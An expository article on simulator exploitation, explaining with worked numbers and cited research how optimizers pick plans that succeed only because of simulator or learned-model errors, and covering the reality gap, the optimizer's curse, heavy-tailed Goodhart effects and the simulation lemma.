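# How optimizers exploit simulator errors when plans are checked in simulation

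## Simulators, plans and the gap between simulated and real results

A simulator is a program that predicts what happens when someone carries out a plan. Suppose an agent plans its route through a maze in a simulator built from recorded moves, and the simulator wrongly lets it pass through a wall at one spot. The legal route takes 7 steps and the route through the wall takes 3, so a search for the shortest route returns the 3-step plan. In the actual maze, the agent bumps into the wall and never reaches the goal. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) uses this hypothetical case to motivate a way of repairing such simulators with human judgements. The premise is realistic, since the small neural networks trained for the paper, each on 500 recorded moves in mazes of 10 by 10 cells, predicted about 88% of moves correctly.

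The search in this story picked the plan because the prediction was wrong. The search itself worked correctly, and its score (fewer steps is better) was sensible. This is called simulator exploitation, where a search reaches good simulated scores by using the simulator's errors. When the simulator is learned from data, it is usually called model exploitation. An exploiting plan is one whose simulated success depends on such an error. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) call a plan "adversarial" if it reaches the goal in the model's prediction but misses it when executed.

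A plan here can be a sequence of actions, a design such as a robot's body, or a policy, which is a rule that chooses an action in each state. An optimizer is any process that searches for plans with a high score, whether by simulated evolution, reinforcement learning, gradient descent or repeated sampling.

### What a simulator computes

Most simulators used to check plans work one step at a time. The program takes the current state of the world (positions, speeds, the agent's cell in a maze) and an action, and returns the next state or a probability for each possible next state. It often also returns the readings that a robot's sensors would give. The returned state is then used with the next action to compute the second step, and so on to the end of the plan. A reward function gives each step a number, and the total is the plan's simulated score. The plan's real value is how well it does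 when someone carries it out.

A physics engine is a simulator that people write by hand. In a small, well-documented example, *Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) describes a simulation of a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across. Its equations come from elementary physics and control theory, with constants fitted to measurements of the real robot. For each infrared sensor, the program traces ten rays. A ray contributes more when it hits something close, according to a formula with two fitted constants, 3515.0 and −91.4. The simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a second. It models the distance to the nearest object but not the height of objects, because early trials suggested that height did not matter. Anyone can read these choices in the code and dispute them individually.

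A world model is a simulator learned from data, usually a neural network. The data are recorded transitions, each consisting of a state $s$, an action $a$ and the next state $s'$. The network assigns a probability $\hat{T}_\theta(s' \mid s, a)$ to the next state given the current state and action. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible, by maximizing the average of $\log \hat{T}_\theta(s' \mid s, a)$ over the recorded transitions. In a latent world model, an encoder compresses each observation into a list of numbers, and the network predicts the next list.

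That formula covers only the states and actions in the log. The network still returns predictions for other states and actions, in the same format and with no warning that they may be unreliable. The maze model learns that walls are solid only to the extent that the logged collisions with walls imply it, because no one programmed that rule in.

### Four sources of error

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work on moving robot controllers from simulation to hardware, starts from the premise that no simulator is perfect. It lists many causes of simulator error, including missing effects, wrong parameters, numerical approximation and programming bugs.

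Missing effects are those that matter in the real world but that the simulator leaves out. Few robot simulators include the battery. A motor's torque scales with the voltage it gets, and the voltage sags when the robot draws a lot of power at once. A fast movement that works in simulation may therefore need more torque than the real robot can produce at that moment. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017) give aerodynamics as another example in *20 Years of Reality Gap*, and point out that a few dozen trials on a robot are too few to add a missing effect to a simulator.

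A simulator can have the right equations but use the wrong values for their parameters. Friction, mass and inertia are hard to measure precisely, and some of them change as the machine wears. A controller tuned to the wrong friction value will overshoot or undershoot.

Simulators approximate motion numerically because physical motion is continuous, while a computer advances in steps. Suppose a ball flies at 10 metres per second and the program checks for collisions every hundredth of a second. The ball moves 10 cm between checks, so it can pass through a wall 5 cm thick without the program recording a collision. Shorter steps reduce this error but take more computing time. This trade-off is most severe for searches that run the most simulations. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis note that an evolutionary experiment may call the simulator millions of times, and they doubt that any simulator will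 be both fast enough for that and accurate enough to trust.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated organisms. In one, Robert Feldt was evolving control software to stop aircraft as they land on a carrier. He expected a long search, but solutions with near-perfect scores appeared almost at once. They exploited a bug by braking so violently that the number for the force grew too large for its place in memory and rolled over to zero, which the scoring rule scored as a very gentle landing.

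World models fail in similar ways, though the cause is harder to locate than a faulty line of code. Sparse training data leaves gaps, as a missing equation does, and errors in the data can have the same effect as a bug. On one navigation task, Tian and colleagues traced failing plans to position labels in the training data that did not match the accompanying camera frames.

How large is the resulting gap? Aljalbout and colleagues separate two quantities that are easy to run together. What they call the reality gap is a difference between two environments: the average distance between the simulator's predictions and what really happens, over the states and actions that come up in the real system. The performance gap is a difference for one policy $\pi$, namely $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$, its expected score in simulation against its expected score in reality. (The older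 and looser use of "reality gap" covers this too: a plan behaves one way in simulation and another way in the physical world.)

The distinction matters for searches because a simulator's average error can be tiny even if it is badly wrong in situations that real systems rarely encounter, and a plan can lead straight to those situations. A search can also steer plans away from badly simulated behaviour. On a four-legged robot, Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis found a difference of more than 100% between simulated and real fitness when they transferred the plan with the best simulated score. The difference was under 10% for plans from a search that used trials on the robot to avoid badly simulated behaviour. The gap therefore depends on the plan as well as the simulator. Because the formula takes an absolute value, a plan that does better in reality than in simulation also has a performance gap,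 although this is not exploitation.

### A wrong simulator or a wrong score

Even with an accurate simulator, a plan can score well but disappoint if the objective is misspecified, meaning that the score rewards the wrong thing. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) has clear examples of both exploited simulator errors and misspecified objectives. Sims bred creatures made of blocks in a simulated physical world, keeping the best performers of each generation and mutating copies of them. His video includes outtakes of what he describes as "unexpected methods of cheating".

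Lehman and colleagues describe how Sims tried to evolve walking by scoring each creature on its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like motion, but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them somersaulting to keep going a little longer. This was physically valid, since a tall body has potential energy that falling turns into speed. Sims fixed the problem by changing the test so that creatures had time to settle before their motion counted.

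Some of the swimmers twitched small body parts very fast and swam at unrealistic speeds, because the program's approximation of motion was inaccurate for fast movements. The score was fine here, since a creature that really swam that fast would have been a success, so the simulated physics needed fixing.

If both creatures were built out of real blocks, the tower would fall over about as fast as the simulator predicted. Its simulated score and real value would agree, but the experimenter still wouldn't have the behavior they wanted. The twitcher would shiver in the water and barely move. A physical trial therefore exposes a simulator error, but it may only confirm the score of a plan that games a bad objective. A more accurate simulator wouldn't fix the tower, because the problem is in the objective.

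The same split appears in the algebra. For a policy, the expected score is

$$J = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F(s,a),$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $F(s,a)$ is how often the policy is expected to do so, with later visits counting for less. A misspecified objective is an error in $R$. A simulator error is an error in the predicted $F$. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer, Abel and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, use this form to compare the two failures, and they prove a lopsided relation between them. Whenever a wrong model ranks two policies in the wrong order, some wrong reward function would produce the same reversal under the true dynamics. The converse is false: some reversals that a bad reward produces have no counterpart in any bad model. One practical consequence is that a bad ranking alone does not identify its cause. Somebody has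 to compare the predicted motion with the actual motion.

Some cases can be classified as either misspecified scores or simulator errors. Lehman and colleagues also describe physicists who provided their model of the forces between carbon atoms for an evolutionary search for low-energy structures. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. Lehman and colleagues classify this as a misspecified score. The energy model did serve as the score, but it also predicted carbon's behavior incorrectly, which makes this a simulator error too by the definitions above. The physicists patched the model, but the next search violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

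### Searching, filtering and testing

The same faulty simulator can be harmless or ruinous depending on how people use it.

One way to use a simulator is to search inside it, using simulated scores to choose what the optimizer tries next. The cross-entropy method, a standard planner, does this. In the setting that Tian and colleagues studied, it draws 300 action sequences, scores them all in the world model, keeps the best 30, draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those, and repeats for 30 rounds. It therefore scores 9,000 candidates to produce a single plan. If an error in the model raises the scores of a few early candidates, later rounds draw more candidates similar to those few.

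A simulator can also filter finished plans from another source, such as a team of engineers or another program. Because these plans were made without simulated scores, none has been fitted to the simulator's errors. Filtering can still select plans that pass only because of an error. If a simulator wrongly passes one bad plan in a hundred, about two will get through in a batch of 200 bad plans. And if the people who made the plans see which ones were rejected, revise them and resubmit, the process becomes a slow search for plans that pass the simulator.

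Testing a single plan once, with the plan fixed beforehand, carries the least risk of exploiting simulator errors. The simulator may well be wrong about that plan, but its errors did not affect the choice, so there is no special reason to expect them to favour it. In the maze example, someone who draws the 7-step route on paper and runs it once in the faulty model gets the correct answer, because the route never touches the stretch of wall that is modelled wrongly.

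The risk therefore depends on how much search the simulated score has guided, or in other words on the search budget: the number of candidates tried, or the number of rounds of improvement. Tian and colleagues have unusually direct evidence for this, because they executed the planner's current plan after every round. In one of their tasks, Wall, an agent must get from one room to another through a door. Over 148 such problems, the plan succeeded 56% of the time after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The world model, the problems and the planner were the same throughout. Over the first 30 rounds the cost that the model predicted kept falling, so by the model's own measure the plans were still improving. ("Executed" here means run in the task's original simulator, which stands in for reality.)

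Running a planner for many rounds does not always make its plans worse. The first 11 rounds on Wall improved the plans. In seven of thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8% of them.

### Where the names come from

Several groups of researchers ran into this problem and named it separately, which makes the literature harder to search than it should be.

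The term "reality gap" comes from robotics and appears in the title of a 1995 paper by Jakobi and colleagues. They worked in evolutionary robotics, where testing every candidate controller on a physical robot takes too long, so simulation is hard to avoid. They quote the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought it a "near certainty" that "programs which work well on simulated robots will completely fail on real robots". Once they had a good simulation, however, they never saw a controller whose real behaviour bore no resemblance to its simulated behaviour, and they came to treat the match as a matter of degree. They judged the match by eye, and they admit that their small robot was probably much easier to simulate than most.

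The other names come from work on learned models. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* reports that "model bias" was in use by the early 2010s and had roots in 1990s control theory. "Planner overfitting" describes a planner that finds spurious shortcuts in a learned model. The term comes from statistics, where a curve overfits when it fits the noise in a small sample. Nan Jiang and colleagues first treated the problem formally in 2015, relating it to how far ahead the planner looks when data are scarce. "Model exploitation" became a set phrase only after papers by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2018 and by Michael Janner and colleagues in 2019, although Jeff Schneider had written of "exploiting" a model's uncertainty in 1996.

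The names differ slightly in meaning. "Reality gap" and "model bias" describe a mismatch that exists whether or not anyone searches, while "planner overfitting" and "model exploitation" describe how a search exploits that mismatch. The formal definition in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* falls between the two. It counts a model as exploitable if, for at least one pair of policies, the one that is better in the model is worse in reality. The difference in value can be very small, and a planner may never have encountered the pair.

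## Why picking the best simulated score favours simulator errors

Every plan's simulated score $S$ is the sum of its real value $V$ and the simulator's error about that plan, $X$:

$$S = V + X.$$

An optimizer selects plans only by simulated score, which is the sum of a plan's real value and the simulator's error. A point of error therefore helps a plan win exactly as much as a point of real value. The harm depends mostly on how the errors are distributed and whether they are related to the real values.

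### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They studied decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than its estimate, on average.

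The curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart. When they are spaced one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07 and the analyst picks the best option 98% of the time. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in its simulation model.

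The general argument takes one line. Let $w$ be the plan with the highest score and $b$ the plan with the highest real value. Whatever the errors turn out to be, $S_w \ge S_b$, because $w$ won. If each plan's error averages zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[S_w] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[S_b] \;=\; V_b \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[V_w].$$

The gap between the two ends is the winner's average error, so that error cannot be negative. If there is a single best plan and errors sometimes make another plan win, the average error is positive.

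*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a version of this problem with sequential choices. An agent can go right and get zero reward, or go left to a state that offers many actions, each with a noisy reward that averages −0.1. Going left therefore loses on average, whichever action the agent then takes. But with enough noisy rewards to choose from, one will probably look good, and the agent may go left to get it.

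Unlike this kind of noise, the error in many simulators is the same every time a plan is run, so averaging repeated runs doesn't reduce it. Chance enters through which plans the search happens to try. For the curse to carry over, errors that average zero over all plans must also be unrelated to real value, or at least not cancel it. For example, a simulator that reported exactly half of every plan's real value, positive or negative, could have errors averaging zero over all plans, but it would still pick the right winner and would underestimate that plan's value.

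### When errors are normally distributed

Suppose plans' real values and the simulator's errors are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A plan's score is their sum, so scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the best score among 1,000 plans averages about $3.24 \times 1.41 \approx 4.6$. Value and error vary equally, so on average each makes up half of any given score. The plan with the best score therefore has an average real value of about 2.3.

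With unequal spreads, the real share of a score is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}\, S,$$

where $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_X$ are the standard deviations of value and error. If errors are three times as spread out as values, the share falls to a tenth. The best of 1,000 plans then scores about 10 and is worth about 1.

More search still helps here. With equal spreads again, going from 1,000 plans to 10,000 raises the winning plan's real value from 2.3 to 2.7. The overestimate grows by the same amount, so the simulated score becomes a less accurate forecast of real value.

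Anyone who knows the two spreads can correct the forecast by multiplying the winner's score by the real share. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested a correction of this kind on language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of questions. Here, the equivalent of simulator error is the chance variation in which questions are in the set. With 16 questions, the winners' average advantage differed from their average advantage on held-out questions by 5.0 percentage points before the correction and by 0.6 after it.

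They also found that, over whole runs, the final score on the selection questions exceeded accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Using more questions reduces that error, but rerunning a deterministic simulator does not reduce its error. When the correction multiplies every score by the same number, it improves the forecast but doesn't change which plan is chosen. Estimating $\sigma_X$ for a simulator also requires real-world results.

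### When a bug is rare

Normal errors are fairly benign because very large ones almost never occur. Bugs don't behave like that. Suppose 1 plan in 1,000 triggers a bug worth more than any honest score. The winner then exploits the bug whenever the search has tried at least one such plan, which for $N$ independently drawn plans has probability

$$1 - 0.999^N.$$

If a simulator has a bug that affects 0.1% of plans, the chance that at least one plan in an independent random sample triggers it is 9.5% for 100 plans, 63% for 1,000 and over 99.9% for 10,000. Yet the simulator would be very accurate by most measures, because the bug doesn't affect the other 99.9% of plans.

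We can see how this affects real results by adding the bug to the normal case with equal spreads and assuming that the plans that trigger it have an average real value of 0, the same as a plan picked at random.

| Plans tried | Best score, no bug | Its real value | Chance that the winner exploits the bug | Winner's average real value, with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1% | 1.1 |
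| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 9.5% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 63% | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | over 99.9% | 0.0 |

As the search checks more plans, the winner's real value rises at first, peaks at about 1.6 somewhere between 100 and 200 plans, and then falls until the search does no better than a random pick. The winner's simulated score only goes up, so it doesn't show where the real value peaks.

The exact numbers assume independent draws. An optimizer that concentrates on high-scoring plans may reach the bug much sooner if nearby plans get part of the bug's score boost, but it may never reach a bug far from where it started.

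Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a more general result about picking the top-scoring candidate from a batch of AI-generated answers. If the scores are sorted into bands, then as the batch grows, the chance that the winner is correct approaches the share of correct candidates in the highest band that any candidate can reach, and accuracy in the lower bands stops mattering. In the rare-bug case, the highest band contains only plans that exploit the bug, so the chance that the winner is correct approaches zero.

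This suggests capping the score. In the example, every score above 2 would count as a tie, and the winner would be chosen at random from the tied plans. About 8% of the plans that don't exploit the bug reach the cap. They far outnumber the plans that do exploit it, so the winner exploits the bug only about 1.3% of the time, however long the search runs. The winner's average real value settles at about 1.3, which is less than the 1.6 available from stopping the search at the right moment, but capping doesn't require knowing when to stop.

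### Heavy-tailed errors

The rare bug is an extreme case of a more general problem. The tail of a distribution describes how quickly large values become improbable. In a normal distribution, they become improbable extremely fast. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential decay. Formally, this means that $e^{tx}\Pr(X > x)$ grows without limit as $x$ increases, for every $t > 0$.

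*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is about reward models, which are learned scores used to train language models, but part of its mathematics applies to any score of the form $V + X$, where $V$ is real value and $X$ is error. This part analyses how the average real value of candidates scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises, when $V$ and $X$ are independent.

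- If the errors are heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the one above) and the real values have a sufficiently lighter tail, the average real value falls back to the average over all candidates. Selecting on an extreme score is then no better than picking at random.
- If the error tail is light enough, as a normal distribution's is, and real value has no upper limit, the average real value grows without limit.

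The bad case is named after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Whether the top scorers are good plans depends on how quickly larger errors become rarer. A plan can reach a score of 6 with an ordinary value near 0 and an error above 6, or with a value and an error that are both above 3. If both quantities are standard normal, an error above 6 has a probability of about one in a billion, and the second combination is about 1,800 times more likely. High scorers therefore tend to be good plans that also had favourable errors. If the value is still standard normal but the chance of an error above $x$ falls only as $1/x^3$, an error above 6 has a probability of 1 in 216, and the second combination is about 90 times less likely than the first. Most of the top scorers are then ordinary plans with very large errors.

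Heavy tails can therefore cancel all the benefit of search, or even make search harmful. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where optimizing the measure further doesn't help the real goal, from a strong one, where it harms the goal. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines which law applies.

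The effect of selection also depends on how errors vary with the plan, and simulator errors are rarely independent of what the plan does. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which light-tailed errors still make selection fail. Suppose real value is standard normal. The error is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 for plans with a value between −1 and 1, and exactly zero for all other plans. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of value, yet the average real value of the selected plans goes to 0 as the score threshold rises. A mediocre plan can score 6 through an error of about three standard deviations, whereas an excellent plan has no error and must have a real value of 6, which almost never happens.

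*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and reaches a similar conclusion. In one of its cases, large discrepancies tend to occur with small real values, and optimizing the score drives the real value to zero. The real value then falls faster when the discrepancy distribution has a lighter tail.

Sims's evolved swimmers show how large simulator errors can be linked to poor real performance. The simulator made its largest errors on creatures that twitched, and twitching is a poor way to swim.

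Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found score distributions that looked mostly light-tailed, though they could test only a small fraction of possible inputs. They suspect that training against reward models has reduced real quality because error and value are dependent, rather than because the errors are heavy-tailed. These findings do not transfer directly to physics engines, where a numerical fault, such as the overflow in the carrier-landing program, can produce a score of almost any size. Kwa and colleagues note that bounding the score rules out the heavy-tailed failure, but this would not have helped in the carrier-landing case, because the bug's near-perfect score would have been within the bounds.

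### Simulation optimization bias

So far we have considered one simulator with fixed errors, but roboticists often use many because they don't know the exact mass or friction of the real system. In domain randomization, they draw these parameters at random, build a simulator from each draw, and score each plan by its average across these simulators. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, derive the optimizer's curse for this setting and call it the simulation optimization bias.

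Write $J(\theta, \xi)$ for the expected score of plan $\theta$ in a simulator with parameters $\xi$, and $J(\theta)$ for its average over all possible parameter values. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the optimizer works with $n$ sampled simulators:

$$\hat{J}_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\theta, \xi_i).$$

The simulation optimization bias is the average best score on the sample minus the best score that any plan achieves over the whole family:

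$$b_n = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\theta \hat{J}_n(\theta)\Big] - \max_\theta J(\theta).$$

To show that it is never negative, Muratore and colleagues use Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Taking a maximum is convex. Picture each sample of simulators as a list of scores, one per plan. Someone who may choose a new favourite on every list does at least as well, on average, as someone who has to choose one plan for all of them. Therefore

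$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\theta \hat{J}_n(\theta)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{J}_n(\theta)\big] \;=\; \max_\theta J(\theta).$$

The last equality holds because a plan's average score over randomly drawn simulators equals, in expectation, its average over the family. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) uses the same inequality for decisions optimized on a data sample, and identifies the resulting bias as Smith and Winkler's curse.

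In a small example, a floor is either rough or slippery, with equal probability. Plan A scores 10 on a rough floor and 0 on a slippery one, plan B scores 0 and 10, and plan C scores 6 on both. Across both floors, A and B average 5 and C averages 6, so C is best. With one sampled simulator, the optimizer always finds a plan that scores 10, so the bias is $10 - 6 = 4$. With two sampled simulators, half of the samples contain the same floor twice and give a best score of 10, and the other half contain both floors and give 6. The average is 8, so the bias drops to 2. Muratore and colleagues prove that adding simulators never increases the expected bias.

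The bias of 4 is the gap between the winner's simulated score and the best plan's real score. With one simulator, the winner is always A or B, whose real score averages 5, so the disappointment, which is the gap between the winner's simulated and real scores, averages 5. The extra point is the real score lost by choosing A or B instead of the best plan.

Muratore and colleagues illustrate this bias with a person strapped into a catapult on either Mars or Venus. The person wants to fly as low as possible and can adjust only the spring. Even with 30 sampled planets, the bias is about 0.9 metres. They later built SPOTA, a training algorithm that stops once an estimate related to this bias is small enough.

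The proof assumes that the real world is one more draw from the simulated family, which Muratore and colleagues acknowledge nobody can guarantee for a real system. Sampling more simulators removes the error due to chance in which simulators are drawn, but it can't reveal an effect that is missing from all of them. Suppose the actual floor slopes and none of the simulators includes a slope. As $n$ grows, the bias shrinks to zero and the optimizer settles on plan C with a predicted score of 6. If C slides off the sloping floor and scores 1, the prediction is still wrong by 5.

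### Errors that fresh data does not remove

Learned models have the same weakness. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examine the common safeguard of training one model to choose a policy and a second model, on separate data, to evaluate it. This protects against random noise, because the second model's noise is unrelated to the choice, but not against errors that both models share.

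Their simplest example has one setting, $t$, between 0 and 1. The true outcome climbs steadily to its peak at $t_0$, just short of 1, then drops to zero at $t = 1$. The analyst fits a straight line through the origin to unlimited, noiseless data. If the peak is 100 at $t_0 = 0.99$, the line fits well, with a typical error of about 6. But the line keeps rising until $t = 1$, so the optimizer picks that setting, where the line predicts 99.5 and the true outcome is 0. A second line fitted to fresh data would be identical and would make the same wrong prediction.

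Bastani and colleagues admit that a cliff that sharp is contrived, but their other test is more realistic. They built an artificial version of the problem of assigning refugees to cities to raise employment, and arranged it so that no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method still reported gains of around 60%, well within the 22–75% claimed in published studies of the real problem. The method would therefore have reported such gains whether or not they were real. This doesn't show that the published gains were false, and one of the teams has since produced estimates that don't rely on a model, which they accept as establishing real gains. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that optimized decisions using an estimated model. Of these, 53 also evaluated the result with a model, and 35 of those 53 used the same model for both.

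### Pass-or-fail checks

Many checks return a verdict instead of a score: the robot reached the goal or it didn't. Here the error takes the form of wrong verdicts, and Bayes's rule gives the confidence that a passing plan deserves. Let $g$ be the share of candidate plans that would really work. For a check that passes 95% of good plans and 1% of bad ones,

$$\Pr(\text{good} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.95\,g}{0.95\,g + 0.01\,(1-g)}.$$

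If half of the candidates are good, then out of 1,000 plans, 475 good ones and 5 bad ones pass, so a plan that passes has about a 99% chance of being good. If only 1 in 1,000 is good, then out of 100,000 plans, 95 good ones and 999 bad ones pass, and the chance falls to about 9%. The check passes 95% of good plans and 1% of bad ones in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how many of the candidates are good. When a search is for something difficult, good candidates are usually rare.

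Trying more plans doesn't fix this. Iyengar gives an exact formula for a procedure that draws $N$ candidates and picks at random among those that pass:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \frac{a}{s}\big(1 - (1-s)^N\big),$$

where $a$ is the chance that a candidate is good and passes, and $s$ is the chance that it passes at all. The bracket is the probability that something passes, which approaches 1 as $N$ grows. The fraction $a/s$ is the confidence from Bayes's rule, and $N$ doesn't appear in it. When 1 plan in 1,000 is good, 100 candidates give a success rate of about 6%, and no number of candidates gets it above 9%. With 10,000 candidates the batch almost certainly contains a good plan, but the procedure still hands over a bad one ten times out of eleven.

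A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes. A second independent check of this quality would raise the confidence from 9% to about 90%, but running the same deterministic simulator twice leaves it at 9%. Different checkers can share mistakes too. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark fooled at least six of eight AI judges.

Nobody knows $g$ in practice, but a long run of failures is evidence that it is low. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had human experts re-examine mathematical solutions that an automatic checker had accepted. Of the solutions that took the model two attempts, 28% were wrong, compared with 35% of those that took three or four and 49% of those that took five to eight. A plan that passes on the five-hundredth attempt therefore deserves more suspicion than one that passes on the first, even if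 their simulation results look the same.

The number of attempts worth making depends on how much harm a false pass does. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) shows this for computer programs that pass their tests but contain subtle bugs. If accepting such a program does harm, the best number of attempts is finite and low, even if computing is free. If the harm is large enough, the best number is zero. When a plan that passed has a 9% chance of working, carrying it out is worthwhile only if a failure loses less than about a tenth of what a success gains.

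## How much model error a long plan can tolerate

A simulator can predict single steps almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about a long plan, because each prediction starts from the state that the previous one produced. Suppose a model puts 1% of its probability on the wrong next states at every step. After one step, the predicted and actual distributions over states overlap by at least 99%. Each later step preserves at least 99% of the remaining overlap, so at least 90% is left after 10 steps, but the guarantee falls to about 37% after 100 steps and about 5% after 300.

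*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses this overlap to derive a limit on the error in a plan's predicted score. If each step earns between 0 and 1 point, the predicted total for a 10-step plan can be wrong by at most 0.44 points. For a 100-step plan the limit is 37 points, more than 80 times as large for a plan ten times as long.

### The simulation lemma

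If a model's one-step predictions are accurate enough in every state, its score for any policy is close to the real score. This general result is called the simulation lemma. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* while designing an agent that explores an unknown environment. They needed to know how many times the agent must try each action before its model is reliable. In their version, the error permitted in each transition probability shrinks with the fourth power of the number of steps, so doubling a plan's length can require sixteen times the accuracy.

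Later versions are less strict. They use a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, and multiply a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. These weights add up to $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$, the effective horizon, which is 10 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. A policy that earns a full point at every step scores $h$.

Let $\delta$ be the worst-case model error, meaning the largest share of probability that the model puts on wrong next states, over all states and actions. If the rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1, Lobel and Parr's version is

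$$|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)| \;\le\; h - \frac{h}{1 + (h-1)\,\delta}.$$

The earlier bound was $\delta h(h-1)$. With an effective horizon $h$ of 100 and a worst-case model error $\delta$ of 0.05, it allows an error of 495 points, although no policy can score more than 100. The new bound gives 83 for the same values. The earlier bound is looser because it adds another 5% error at every step, even for probability that the model has already misplaced.

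No smaller bound is possible under these assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. In reality, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the model, it has a chance $\delta$ at each step of moving to a state that gives no reward and that it can never leave. The model therefore underestimates the reward, and swapping the model and reality gives an overestimate of the same size. The error is this large because the move is permanent. The same $\delta$ causes a much smaller error in a task where the agent can recover within a step or two.

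The lemma also implies that if a planner finds the best policy in the model, that policy does worse in reality than the truly best policy by at most twice the bound. This is because the model can undervalue the truly best policy by up to the bound and overvalue the chosen policy by up to the same amount. More search doesn't weaken this guarantee, because $\delta$ bounds the error even in the worst state a search could find.

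### Why imperfect models misrank policies

A simulator that got every policy's score wrong could still be safe to optimize against if it ranked the policies correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that this almost never happens when the set of policies is large. Its main theorem assumes that policies don't all have the same score in reality, and it excludes models that give every policy the same score (trivial models) and models that rank all policies exactly as reality does. Every other model is exploitable, meaning it puts at least one pair of policies in the wrong order, on any policy set that contains an open subset. An open subset here includes some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities.

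The argument compares gradients, which describe how fast a score changes as each action probability changes. Suppose a driving policy has an adjustable probability of braking at each of two corners. Raising the first probability by 0.01 adds 0.02 to the simulated score and 0.01 to the real one. Raising the second by 0.01 adds 0.01 to the simulated score and 0.02 to the real one. The model correctly predicts that more braking helps at both corners. But if an optimizer raises the first probability by 0.01 and lowers the second by 0.01, the simulated score rises by 0.01 and the real score falls by 0.01. The model ranks the new policy above the old one, even though the new one is worse, because it overestimates the benefit of braking at the first corner relative to the second.

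A small change of this kind exists whenever the two gradients point in different directions. It can be ruled out only if they point in exactly the same direction at every policy in the open subset. Each score is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so this agreement would extend from the subset to all policies. The model's scores would then rank all policies in the same order as the real scores, a case the theorem excludes.

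Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) proved a similar result for misspecified objectives in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Their proof relies on scores being linear in how often a policy visits each state and action. The proof doesn't extend to wrong models, because the same policy has different visit frequencies under different dynamics, which is why the newer paper uses the gradient argument.

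The theorem also applies to near-optimal policies, however narrowly that set is defined, and to nearly deterministic ones, so the misranked pairs aren't limited to bad policies that no optimizer would return. Misranking two near-optimal policies does little harm, because if both are within 0.1 points of the best real score, choosing the worse one loses at most 0.1 points. The larger danger is a policy that is near-optimal only in the model, and the theorem doesn't show how much worse such a policy is in reality.

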